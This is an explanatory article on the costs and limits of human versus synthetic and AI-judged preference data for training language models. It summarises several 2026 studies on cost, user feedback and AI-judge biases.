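*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to models instead of asking a judge which answer is better. A model's answer scores higher if reading it helps a judging model predict other models' answers. For example, if it raises the probability that the judging model assigns to another answer from 10% to 20%, its score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A developer would still need outside evidence to check that the models don't share a mistake.

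### What the same money buys

Human ratings have to be much better than synthetic ones to justify their price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimated in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) that a human comparison costs $1.30. Their synthetic comparisons cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. For each one, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a prompt and two answers, and a larger model judged them 32 times in random order.

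The team used the data to train three small open models, first on the preferred answers and then on the choices. To test the models, the team had an AI judge compare each one's answers to 2,048 prompts against reference answers.

On helpfulness, a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data produced most of the improvement, and more synthetic data then helped little or did harm. HelpSteer3, a set of ratings from people given instructions, had little effect at budgets up to $1,000. With 10,000 comparisons, which cost $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human comparisons may therefore be at least as useful as the same number of synthetic ones, but they cost over a hundred times as much.

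On summarisation, human data performed worse than synthetic data even with a budget of $13,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Spending 95–99% of the $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data gave win rates of only 52–56%.

Human preference data did not always improve the models. Training on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Reddit users were not asked to judge helpfulness, and they may vote for a comment because it is funny. HelpSteer3's raters followed detailed guidelines, which may explain why their data worked better.

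The results don't show that synthetic data makes models more truthful. The final judge was a model, which may have rated answers in a familiar style more highly. In a check of 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, but both had co-written the study. The price leaves out the cost of developing the models that produced the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues caution that larger models might give different results.

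### What users notice that AI judges miss

Users can provide information that paid raters and AI judges lack. For example, they may have run the code and seen it fail. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether comments in conversations help a model correct its answers.

Researchers took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model insert four kinds of error, which gave 2,000 flawed answers. One error removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each answer, with or without simulated feedback that explained the problem. It fixed 95.6% of the errors with explanatory feedback and 86.3% without any feedback. Telling the model only that something was wrong also helped, but less.

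The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real user comments, after removing those that reflected only personal wishes, such as a request for a vegan recipe. Gemini's revisions resolved the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. For Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often failed to pick the improved revision when used as a judge. In cases selected because only the revision with feedback had resolved the user's problem, it preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. Otherwise it chose the other revision or called a tie. It seemed to favor changes in style over corrections to the content.

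The study used a model to judge whether each revision had resolved the problem. Those judgments agreed well with human checks on the inserted errors but only weakly on real feedback, so the numbers for real feedback are less certain. Users can also be wrong. If a user insists that sinks drain the other way in Australia, a revision that agrees follows the feedback but makes the answer worse. The study used the comments to revise individual answers, not to train a model. Before training on such comments, developers would still have to separate useful corrections from mistaken complaints.

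### Where human ratings are hard to replace

Human ratings are easiest to replace where a program can check the result, and hardest where the developer wants to know what people value, such as how they think a chatbot should discuss a divisive political question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data may matter less as automatic rewards spread, but note that it is still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

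AI judges can distort ratings of political and harmful content. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six labelling tasks from social science. All three labelled strong political views as milder than they were. On harmful content, some models avoided the harmful labels and others used them too often. A good average score could hide these opposite mistakes, so the paper recommends measuring errors separately for each label against a set of carefully checked answers.

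Checking an AI judge against experts takes far fewer human ratings than training a model does. If the judge disagrees with experts on 20% of 400 randomly chosen comparisons, its true disagreement rate is probably between 16% and 24%. A developer would need a separate sample for each important subject, because an AI judge that does well on programming questions may be unreliable on rare diseases.
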